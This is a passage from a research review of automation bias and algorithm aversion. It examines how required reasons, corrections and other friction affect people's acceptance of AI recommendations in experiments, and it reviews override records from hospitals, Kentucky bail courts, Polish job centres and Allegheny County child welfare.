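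Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors, as the threshold model predicts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent. When Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and time on the task, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but the fall in corrections remained.

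Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose a share *e* of its answers are wrong, and the extra work raises the proportion of wrong answers that people miss by *u* and lowers the proportion of right answers that they reject by *o*. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *e*)·*o* − *e*·*u*

With four wrong answers in seven, as in the experiment, *o* has to be at least a third larger than *u* for accuracy to improve. If only 5 percent of answers are wrong, *o* needs to be one-nineteenth of *u*. Friction therefore looks better on this measure as the software improves, provided that missing an error does no more harm than making a needless correction. Missing a wrong drug dose would do far more harm than a needless correction.

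One table may also have made the correction requirement look more effective than it was. The AI's figure for BlackBerry, the phone company, was technically correct, but recognizing this took specialist knowledge of two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of participants handled it correctly, so most rejected a right answer. Since there were only three right answers to reject, this table must account for a large share of the needless corrections. Some participants who had to type in a replacement may have left the figure alone because they had no better one, which would have improved their score without improving their judgment.

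The other results suggest that failing to notice errors was a bigger obstacle than the work of correcting them. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with garbled digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of those that broke the definitions in the instructions. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered an earlier survey, those with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate.

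### Reasons for accepting as well as refusing

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested a requirement that applied to both answers, whereas the correction requirement in *Bias in the Loop* applied to only one. Students in a data science course at an American university wrote a short data analysis proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions for improving it, four sound and four flawed by design. The flawed ones recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal.

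The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. The first could accept all eight suggestions at once, reject them all, or choose among them, much as in commercial writing tools. The second had to accept or reject each suggestion separately. The third had to do the same and also write a brief reason for each acceptance or rejection.

| What students had to do | Students | Accepted all eight | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
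|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose all, none or some | 62 | 32% | Not analysed | Not analysed |
| Decide on each one | 65 | 31% | 65% | 81% |
| Decide on each one and give a reason | 64 | 16% | 41% | 86% |

Written reasons cut the acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions was not statistically significant. The students had become better at telling good advice from bad, but an employer who tracked only the overall acceptance rate would have seen it fall from 73 to about 64 percent and might have concluded that they had become more hostile to AI.

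Almost as many students accepted everything when they had to click eight times as when they had a one-click "accept all" button. Tao and colleagues conclude that the number of clicks matters less than the demand for a reason. The finding counts against the idea that small differences in effort explain why people accept AI suggestions wholesale, but eight clicks is little work, and with about 60 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The groups were also too small to settle how much written reasons reduced wholesale acceptance. The fall from 31 to 16 percent narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, while the fall in flawed suggestions accepted clearly met it.

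Beck's participants missed more errors when refusing took extra work, and Tao's students accepted fewer flawed suggestions when accepting and refusing both took extra work. The two studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, including the task, the participants and whether the extra work was a number or a sentence. Still, the contrast is what we would expect from the threshold model, because extra work on both answers no longer favors acceptance, and people who have to write something either way may have less reason to skip checking the suggestion.

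The experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about a reason from the effect of spending more time. Among students who did not accept everything, the median time spent on decisions was almost five minutes for those who had to write reasons and two minutes for those who did not. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although general suspicion should have reduced the acceptance of sound suggestions too. Half of the suggestions were flawed, a much higher share than current models would normally produce, so the acceptance rates don't show how often people would accept suggestions in everyday use.

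The reasons students wrote are poor evidence of what they had checked. Many who accepted flawed suggestions wrote only "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some who rejected them pasted "Not really necessary" into every box. Even students who were right to reject a suggestion often did so for the wrong reason. Only 14 students who rejected the invented theory questioned whether it was true, while 18 objected solely that it didn't suit their argument. Employers who collect justifications to find out where their software fails would not have learned from these 18 that the theory was invented.

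Accepting a recommendation can have personal drawbacks too. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants' concern about how they would look to others made them 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow an AI's recommendations. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time, but the answers they chose instead were right only about 25 percent of the time. Losing 60 points of accuracy on 4.5 percent of decisions should lower performance by 2.7 points, which matches the observed fall from 80.9 to 78.2 percent. An employer who makes acceptance embarrassing to reduce thoughtless acceptances could therefore discourage people from accepting correct recommendations too.

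### Single features and short trials

Most of these experiments changed one feature and tested it on people who used it only briefly. Tao's students made eight decisions in one class, and Beck's participants made ten. Beck and colleagues suggest that having to supply corrections might feel more burdensome as a task goes on, but ten tables are too few to show this. The meta-analysis of defaults did not separate one-off choices from choices people repeat every working day. With daily use, a property manager might come to resent a preselected rent, or she might stop noticing it.

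The hard stop's effect was strongest in the first three months of the trial and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. It declined even though the alert was rare. Penn Medicine counted 342 alerts in 8,826 prescriptions, including those the control group would have seen. Clinicians may have learned how to get past the screen or when they could safely disregard it. Operators get much more practice when software asks them for a reason thirty times a morning.

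Most of the experiments did not involve a supervisor. Tao's students answered anonymously in an ungraded exercise. Clinicians in the hospital trials had professional reputations to protect, but the pharmacist they spoke to by phone was not their supervisor.

Pay at work can also differ from the bonus in *Bias in the Loop*, where participants might win £0.75 for accuracy. An employer may instead reward speed or the acceptance rate itself, and a manager who loses part of her salary for overriding the software faces a different decision from those participants.

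The combined effect of two features may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In the invented rent example, auto-accept made a difference only when combined with friction. None of the trials of required reasons, corrections or hard stops also varied what happened when the person did nothing, so they could not have detected such an interaction.

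## Experiments on automation bias

The effort of overriding a recommendation can influence an operator only once she suspects that the recommendation is wrong. Experiments on automation bias test how often people suspect wrong advice. Researchers give participants advice that is wrong in some cases and compare their errors with those of people who do the same task without advice. The comparison is necessary because people also make mistakes unaided. If managers with rent software miss 30 bad rents in 100, and managers without it miss 25, the software accounts for only 5 of the misses.

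### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied automation bias in flight simulators. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. The student had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press.

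The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The researchers had warned students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. Students with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions (commission errors).

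The aid still improved their overall performance. The middle row of the table follows from Skitka's other figures by subtraction.

| Events | Correct responses without the aid | Correct responses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| 12 on which it failed | 11.83 | 5.64 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

Students gained about 0.13 correct responses for each event on which the aid was right and lost about 0.52 for each event on which it failed. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five, assuming students didn't become more watchful as it got worse.

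Blind trust doesn't explain the errors well. Students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82 percent of the time, below the true figure of 94 percent, yet they still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they answered that question after the experiment, so their answers may partly reflect how they had behaved.

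### Not looking, or not believing

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attribute such errors largely to how people divide their attention. When several tasks compete, people attend less to the one that a machine seems to be handling. This explanation fits the experiment in which students had to keep one hand on a joystick. If the aid freed some of their attention, though, it did not help them follow the moving target any better than students without the aid.

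An operator can also see the contrary evidence and discount it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A property manager shows the weak form if she never opens the maintenance log, and the strong form if she reads there that the lift is broken but decides that the software must be right. Neither form covers a manager who still thinks the recommended rent is too high but accepts it to avoid her supervisor's questions.

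### Why a changed answer is better evidence

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, Romeo and Conti (2025) report that researchers most often measure automation bias by counting how often people agree with wrong advice. Such agreement is hard to interpret because a person may make the same mistake as the software independently.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists,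 the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

These falls are striking, but they compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. The 60-percentage-point fall among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

Switching from a correct first answer to a wrong recommendation is clearer evidence of automation bias than agreeing with a wrong recommendation. Suppose a flat is worth $1,950 a month and the software recommends $2,060. A manager who publishes $2,060 may already have had that figure in mind, but if she wrote down $1,950 before seeing the recommendation, the software probably changed her mind. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt proposed this measure in their 2012 review of clinical studies, *Automation Bias*, and called such a switch a negative consultation. In the studies they reviewed, clinicians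 made these switches at rates of 6 to 11 percent.

### Pathologists and a tumor threshold

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied the measure to 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with predictions from a real AI system in view. The system was quite inaccurate on about half of the images.

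The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant who had been right without the AI adopted its wrong answer. In 29, a participant who had been wrong adopted its right answer. The AI reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12, but at the threshold, where a decision depends on the estimate, harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones.

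Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 switches as an automation bias rate of 7 percent and note that this is within Goddard's range. The 7 percent is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where a harmful switch was impossible because the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. If a harmful switch was possible in, say, 150 of them, the rate among those would be 25 percent.

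But some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimating tumor cells by eye is imprecise, and a pathologist who says 23 percent one week could easily say 27 percent two weeks later. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without the AI's help, so it can't show how often this happened.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Harmful switches were no more common under time pressure, with 19 in each condition. The wrong estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such wide variation, the difference could be due to chance.

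### How far an estimate moves

Counting switches misses smaller movements towards the advice. Researchers measure these with the weight of advice,

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A manager who thinks of $2,000, sees the software's figure of $2,060 and publishes $2,030 has given the software a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the software, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

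Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that participants gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's prediction when making their final estimate. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a figure one has just seen.

A weight of 0.44 is not necessarily too high, however. Averaging two independent estimates often reduces error, and the paper cites research that treats a weight of about 0.5 as generally rational. Participants also gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than their own earlier estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have had some sense of when it was wrong, though a more careful second look at the image could also explain part of this difference. The 0.30 is better evidence of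 bias than the 0.44, because in those cases participants moved towards predictions that were worse than their own estimates.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. But participants who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. So if a manager says she feels sure about a rent after seeing the recommendation, that may only mean she has accepted it.

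### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked whether future army officers defer to AI more or less than other people do. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. The public sample included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

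Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. In only the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI. As with the pathologists, how serious the bias appears depends heavily on the denominator.

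Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower rate. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases. Whether the source was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group, so the experiment may have measured how people take advice in general more than how they respond to automation.

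The public sample also found the task much harder. Its members identified 52 percent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, barely better than chance, while cadets managed 77 percent. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by switching to the recommendation. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The samples also differed in motivation, nationality and the year in which they took the survey.

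### How general the bias is

Other experiments have found little or no automation bias. Romeo and Conti describe two, by Selten and colleagues (2023) and by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in which people mainly followed advice that agreed with what they already thought. In a third, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants deciding whether to end teachers' contracts were more willing to act on an algorithm's low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. An operator who seems to defer to the software may therefore only be using its advice to justify what she already wanted to do.

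*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that some studies found automation bias because their participants had little at stake. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no knowledge of the task and a strong incentive to finish quickly, while all four of the others gave experts a task from their own field. But Dratsch's radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. Even the most experienced were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, so experience seems to reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

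The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. It also finds that evidence from work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. For example, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed automation bias when using a language model for diagnosis. Fluent, confident prose might make wrong advice harder to resist, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

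Most experiments are too short to show what happens after months of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study in which, three months after clinicians began using AI, they were 6 percent worse at detecting tumors without it. If that happens widely, people will become less able to recognize bad advice the longer they use the software, even if they keep checking its advice.

### Algorithm aversion

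Other research finds that people can also rely too little on automation. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do in their course. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and had to choose whether it would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

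In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let some participants adjust the model's forecasts. These participants were much more willing to use the model, and their forecasts improved as a result. Those who could make only small adjustments were about as willing to use it as those who could make larger ones.

Managers might cooperate more with rent-setting software that lets them change each recommendation by up to 1 percent than with software that offers only "accept" and "reject", even though every published rent would stay close to the software's figure. If their employer counted only exact matches as acceptances and the rest as overrides, their acceptance rate would look low. They might also feel more in control than they are.

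Aversion is as easy to mismeasure as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds, and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. But the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so 44.4 percent would mean that cadets rejected almost nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure probably includes rounds in which participants had already given the right answer and kept it.

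### What tips people one way or the other

The two literatures disagree partly because their experiments gave people different tasks. Dietvorst's participants chose in advance whether to rely on a model for a whole series of forecasts, while Skitka's students responded to one instruction at a time while busy with other tasks. A person can distrust a system in general and still follow it in individual cases. Skitka's students underrated the aid but obeyed it anyway. Radiologists in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), which Romeo and Conti describe, rated advice as worse when it supposedly came from an AI but still relied on it.

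Early experience with a system also affects how much people rely on it. In a study by Nourani and colleagues (2022), people who first saw what a system did well relied on it more and made more errors. Those who first saw its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated it. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's experiment may have had the same effect as a good first week with new software.

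In the original survey of 9,000 people from which the civilian sample came, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew least about AI tended to be averse to it. Those with moderate knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those with extensive knowledge had the best balance. A short training course could therefore make operators more deferential if it gives them confidence in the software without teaching them where it fails.

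An accurate aid can also make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Participants in experiments with many planted errors have good reason to stay alert, so operators whose software is wrong once a month may be more likely than those participants to miss an error.

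### Deciding before seeing the advice

One remedy is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this, along with making people wait for the suggestion and making them request it. According to Romeo and Conti, people given these measures followed wrong suggestions less often than people given simple explanations, and did about as well when the suggestions were right. They also liked and trusted these versions less, because using them took more thought. An employer who chooses software based on staff preferences could therefore end up with the version that does least to prevent these errors.

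Later experiments broadly support having people decide before they see the AI's advice, but they also show a drawback. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues (2023), showing the AI's advice first improved accuracy overall, even though wrong advice influenced clinicians more in that order. When clinicians decided first, some stuck to their own answer after the AI contradicted it, while others trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

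Cao and colleagues (2023) had people make a decision before seeing an AI's suggestion, and varied how long they had before and after it appeared. People trusted their own judgment more when they had longer to study the problem first, and the suggestion influenced them more when they had less time to reconsider. A rule that makes a property manager enter her own figure for 200 flats before 9 a.m. may therefore lead her to make hasty guesses and readily abandon them.

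Whether deciding first improves decisions depends on whether the operator or the software is usually right. If the software is much more accurate, the operator's attachment to her first answer will cause more errors than it prevents. The case for deciding first is stronger when she has information the software lacks, because she can record it before the recommendation leads her to discount it.

### Explanations and warnings

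Explanations have mostly done little to help people judge advice on its merits. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI, improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, radiologists tended to diagnose disease that wasn't there, probably because they concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In other studies, explanations increased unwarranted trust, complex ones added to people's mental workload, and very simple ones left them especially vulnerable to wrong advice. An explanation helps only if people use it to check the answer, and a persuasive one can make checking seem unnecessary.

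Warnings have worked somewhat better. In a second experiment in Skitka's report, some students learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 among students who were told only that they could check the aid. Students ordered to check every instruction followed 3.31, and adding the word "verify" to each message had no detectable effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, perhaps because people can check an instruction they receive but have no cue to look for an unannounced event.

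Pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, although the second student was also busy with multiplication problems. If this holds at work, sending recommendations to a supervisor who relies on the same screen may do little to prevent errors.

### Accountability

Holding people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In a flight simulation with professional pilots, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites another flight simulation in which making participants responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. According to Romeo and Conti's summary of the paper's own experiment on choosing job applicants, stressing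 participants' responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations. Telling them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, and those who checked more made better decisions.

These experiments held people responsible for the quality of their work, so their results are no reason to expect less automation bias when an employer questions only overrides. As the earlier blame examples showed, that practice can make it safer for an employee to follow a wrong recommendation than to override it.

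The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions another proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organization periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. An employer could plant an obviously wrong rent among the software's recommendations and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the employer will know there is a problem, but not whether staff missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet.

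### Experiments in which refusing is free

Most automation bias experiments avoid this ambiguity by making it as easy to refuse advice as to accept it. Kahn's participants could keep their answer or change it, and Rosbach's entered a percentage either way. Nobody had to justify a refusal or face a supervisor. When these participants followed wrong advice, they had presumably failed to notice the error or trusted the advice too much. The experiments are therefore good evidence about trust and attention, but they don't measure how many more errors people would let through if refusing were harder. *Bias in the Loop* is an exception because it required some participants to supply a correction.

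Researchers could extend the same method to friction by requiring a written reason for refusal from a randomly chosen half of the participants.

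## Override records from hospitals, courts, public agencies and insurers

Records from working systems reflect conditions that most experiments leave out, such as supervision, performance targets and the risk of harm to patients. However, neither these conditions nor the level of override friction was randomly assigned. Organisations usually choose the level of friction when they introduce the software, and by then they may already have a view of how good its advice is. Override rates in these records range from under 1 percent to more than 90 percent, and the reasons for this variation are hard to determine.

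### Doctors and drug alerts

When a doctor orders a drug that could react badly with another one the patient takes, the ordering software usually interrupts with an alert. The alert may recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs. The doctor can generally override it with a click, sometimes also picking a reason from a list.

In 2020, physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-drug interaction alerts for inpatients, or 92 percent, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). Such rates are not unusual. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a paper from January 2026, reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90 percent.

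The reasons the Medina physicians gave make the 92 percent override rate harder to interpret. They chose "will monitor as recommended" in 33 percent of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" in another 27 percent. In these cases they kept the drug but said they would follow the rest of the advice. If we count these overrides as acceptances, the rate falls to about 37 percent. But choosing a reason from a list doesn't prove that anyone monitored the patient, and some physicians may have chosen one only because it was the quickest way past the screen.

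Doctors often have good reason to dismiss an alert. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies in drug databases among the causes of high override rates. Frequent false alarms can make dismissal a habit, leading doctors to dismiss the few alerts that matter.

Inattention raises the override rate for medical alerts, whereas it lowers the rate in rent software. A property manager who ignores an auto-accepted rent lets it through, but a doctor who ignores an alert dismisses it, because she is placing an order and wants to finish. If *c* is again the share she checks and *d* the share of those she disagrees with, and she dismisses every alert she hasn't read, her override rate is 1 − *c*(1 − *d*). This comes to 92 percent if she reads every alert and disagrees with 92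 percent of them, or if she reads one in ten and heeds four-fifths of those. The same rate can therefore result from bad software or from a doctor who has stopped reading most alerts, perhaps because the software was bad to begin with.

A more selective alert had a much lower override rate. Some people's genes make them slow to break down common anti-inflammatory painkillers, and one health system warned doctors who ordered these drugs for such patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 37 percent of these alerts (882 of 2,361) between 2020 and 2024. The yearly rate stayed between 34 and 40 percent, so there is no sign that doctors grew tired of the alerts.

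Override rates varied widely within the same records. Doctors overrode 60 percent of alerts for patients who had taken this kind of painkiller before, and 4 percent (37 of 949) for all other patients. Emergency doctors overrode 4 percent and rheumatologists 57 percent, possibly because rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs. Differences in the effort of dismissing an alert can hardly explain gaps this large. A doctor whose patient has taken a painkiller for years without trouble has evidence against the warning, and may reasonably give that evidence more weight than a genetic test. But some of the 60 percent may also reflect reluctance to change an existing treatment.

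### Kentucky judges and the presumption of release

Kentucky's 2011 pretrial law made release without money bail the presumption for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but a judge could depart from it with a few words on the phone. According to The Intercept (2020), nobody oversaw how judges used the risk scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Stevenson and Doleac, in an analysis published by the American Constitution Society (2018), found that the median judge overruled the presumption of release without monetary bail about two-thirds of the time, granting such release to only 37 percent of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. If judges had always followed the presumption, all of these defendants would have been released. The share released rose from 63 to 67 percent, which is higher than 37 percent because it includes people who paid bail.

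Albright finds a larger change in what judges ordered. In the two years after the law took effect, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges did not require to pay for release rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. The two results are compatible because many of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money and left jail anyway.

Albright's figures imply that judges still overrode the presumption in about 54 percent of cases during those first two years, compared with two-thirds in Stevenson and Doleac's analysis. Part of the difference could come from judges returning to their old habits, as The Intercept reports that more than half of the law's initial benefit had disappeared by the start of 2016. The samples also differ. Under the same law, police were to issue citations for many minor offences instead of making arrests, and Albright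 excluded those offences to keep the cases comparable over time.

Kentucky judges overrode the default more often for defendants with higher risk scores. The state's risk tool added up points from a checklist of mostly criminal history, and anything below 14 counted as low or moderate risk. For defendants with no points, the share not required to pay bail rose from 60 percent to roughly 75. For those with 13 points, the highest score that still counted as moderate risk, it rose from 18 percent to about 28. Judges therefore overrode the default for around 25 percent of the first group and 72 percent of the second, although saying "flight risk" took the same two seconds in both cases. The records don't show whether judges disagreed with the tool more about riskier defendants or were more afraid of a scandal if one of them committed a crime.

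The high override rate also depends on where lawmakers put the cutoff. Ninety percent of cases qualified for the presumption, but judges had previously spared only 32 percent of defendants a payment. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. With that cutoff, the same judges using the same risk tool would probably have overridden the presumption far less often. A judge who overrode it may have accepted the prediction that a defendant was at moderate risk but thought that people at moderate risk should pay.

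Because overriding the recommendation was easy, judges had room to treat defendants unequally. Albright also finds that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was Black. Geography added to the gap, because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, according to an earlier paper by Albright summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). More friction might have narrowed these differences by discouraging overrides, but it would have discouraged justified overrides too.

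### Polish clerks and the computer's category

In Poland, the software's decision almost always stood. Job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch, an annual review of technology and human rights. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, each person answered questions with fixed answers, such as 22 possible obstacles to returning to work, and an algorithm turned the answers into a score. The score determined the person's profile, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. Profile I covered 2 percent of the unemployed, profile II 65 percent and profile III 33 percent.

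Being assigned Profile III reduced a person's chances of getting help. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, says that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned that profile.

Clerks could change the category the computer assigned, but they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Satisfaction with the software probably doesn't explain this. AlgorithmWatch cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Clerks may still have agreed with many of the categories, but it would be surprising if they disagreed with so few.

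The advice was also not good enough to justify such a record. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the algorithm failed to meet basic methodological standards. Its data on unemployed people were unreliable, its designers misapplied a model from psychological testing, and they fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analyses.

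Part of the explanation is that the rules made a category difficult to change, as HIIG reports. Accounts of the system also mention clerks' lack of time, their fear of how supervisors would react, and their belief that the computer was objective. Lack of time corresponds to *t* in the threshold model and fear of supervisors' reactions to *q*·*k*, while the belief in objectivity is closer to automation bias. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on mental limitations, such as relying too much on a machine, and neglected the setting in which people work. It groups the influences on Polish clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training in critical thinking would not remove the influences of policy and organisation.

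The unemployed had little power to press clerks to change a wrong category. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, find that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal, although AlgorithmWatch says many still complained under administrative law. When an appeal is unlikely to reverse a wrong category, a clerk risks little by accepting it but has to justify changing it.

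The count of overrides may miss some resistance. A clerk who expected the computer to choose the wrong profile could have steered the interview towards different answers, and the records would show the resulting profile as the computer's choice. Overrides are a poor measure of discretion if people can get the result they want by changing the inputs.

### Allegheny County and the supervisor's approval

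Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, rejected a third of the software recommendations that they needed a supervisor's approval to reject. The workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searches government records on the family and displays a risk score from 1 to 20. One part of the tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. If that placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

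De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that workers had no discretion over, such as reports of sexual abuse. After the tool arrived, workers still investigated about 45 percent of calls, probably because the county was already investigating as many as it had staff for, but they chose more of the high-scoring ones. Among calls whose scores met the threshold of 18 when the researchers recalculated them, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

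Workers investigated only 66 percent of the calls labeled "mandatory" on screen. The default was overridden in the other 34 percent, so the need for approval evidently didn't end disagreement. One reason may be that supervisors also had to ration investigations, and each call they agreed to drop freed someone to investigate another. In the terms of the threshold model, escalation was certain (*q* = 1) but may have been little burden to workers (*k* was low). However, the 34 percent counts only final decisions, so it doesn't show how many more waivers workers wanted but were refused or never requested.

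A technical fault then caused the tool to read some of its inputs as zero, so it displayed scores that were too low or too high. Most of the errors were small, but some put the label on a call that should not have had it or left it off one that should. The fault gave the researchers an unplanned test, because they could later recalculate the scores and compare them with the ones workers had seen.

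Workers investigated 57 percent of the calls labelled by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all labelled calls. They also compensated for scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Social workers' visits to the families supported these choices, as the agency opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underscored families it investigated in that range, compared with 15 percent of the other families it investigated there. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the very highest.

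De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can protect against a system's errors if they are free to overrule it. Their evidence is better than most because it comes from trained staff making real decisions, but it does not show that workers recognised faulty scores. A score counted as faulty if it differed from the one the model should have displayed. A family at lower risk will often sound that way on the phone, so a worker could have chosen not to pursue the call without suspecting the software. The researchers suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have helped workers find the fault, but might also have discouraged them from opening the original records.

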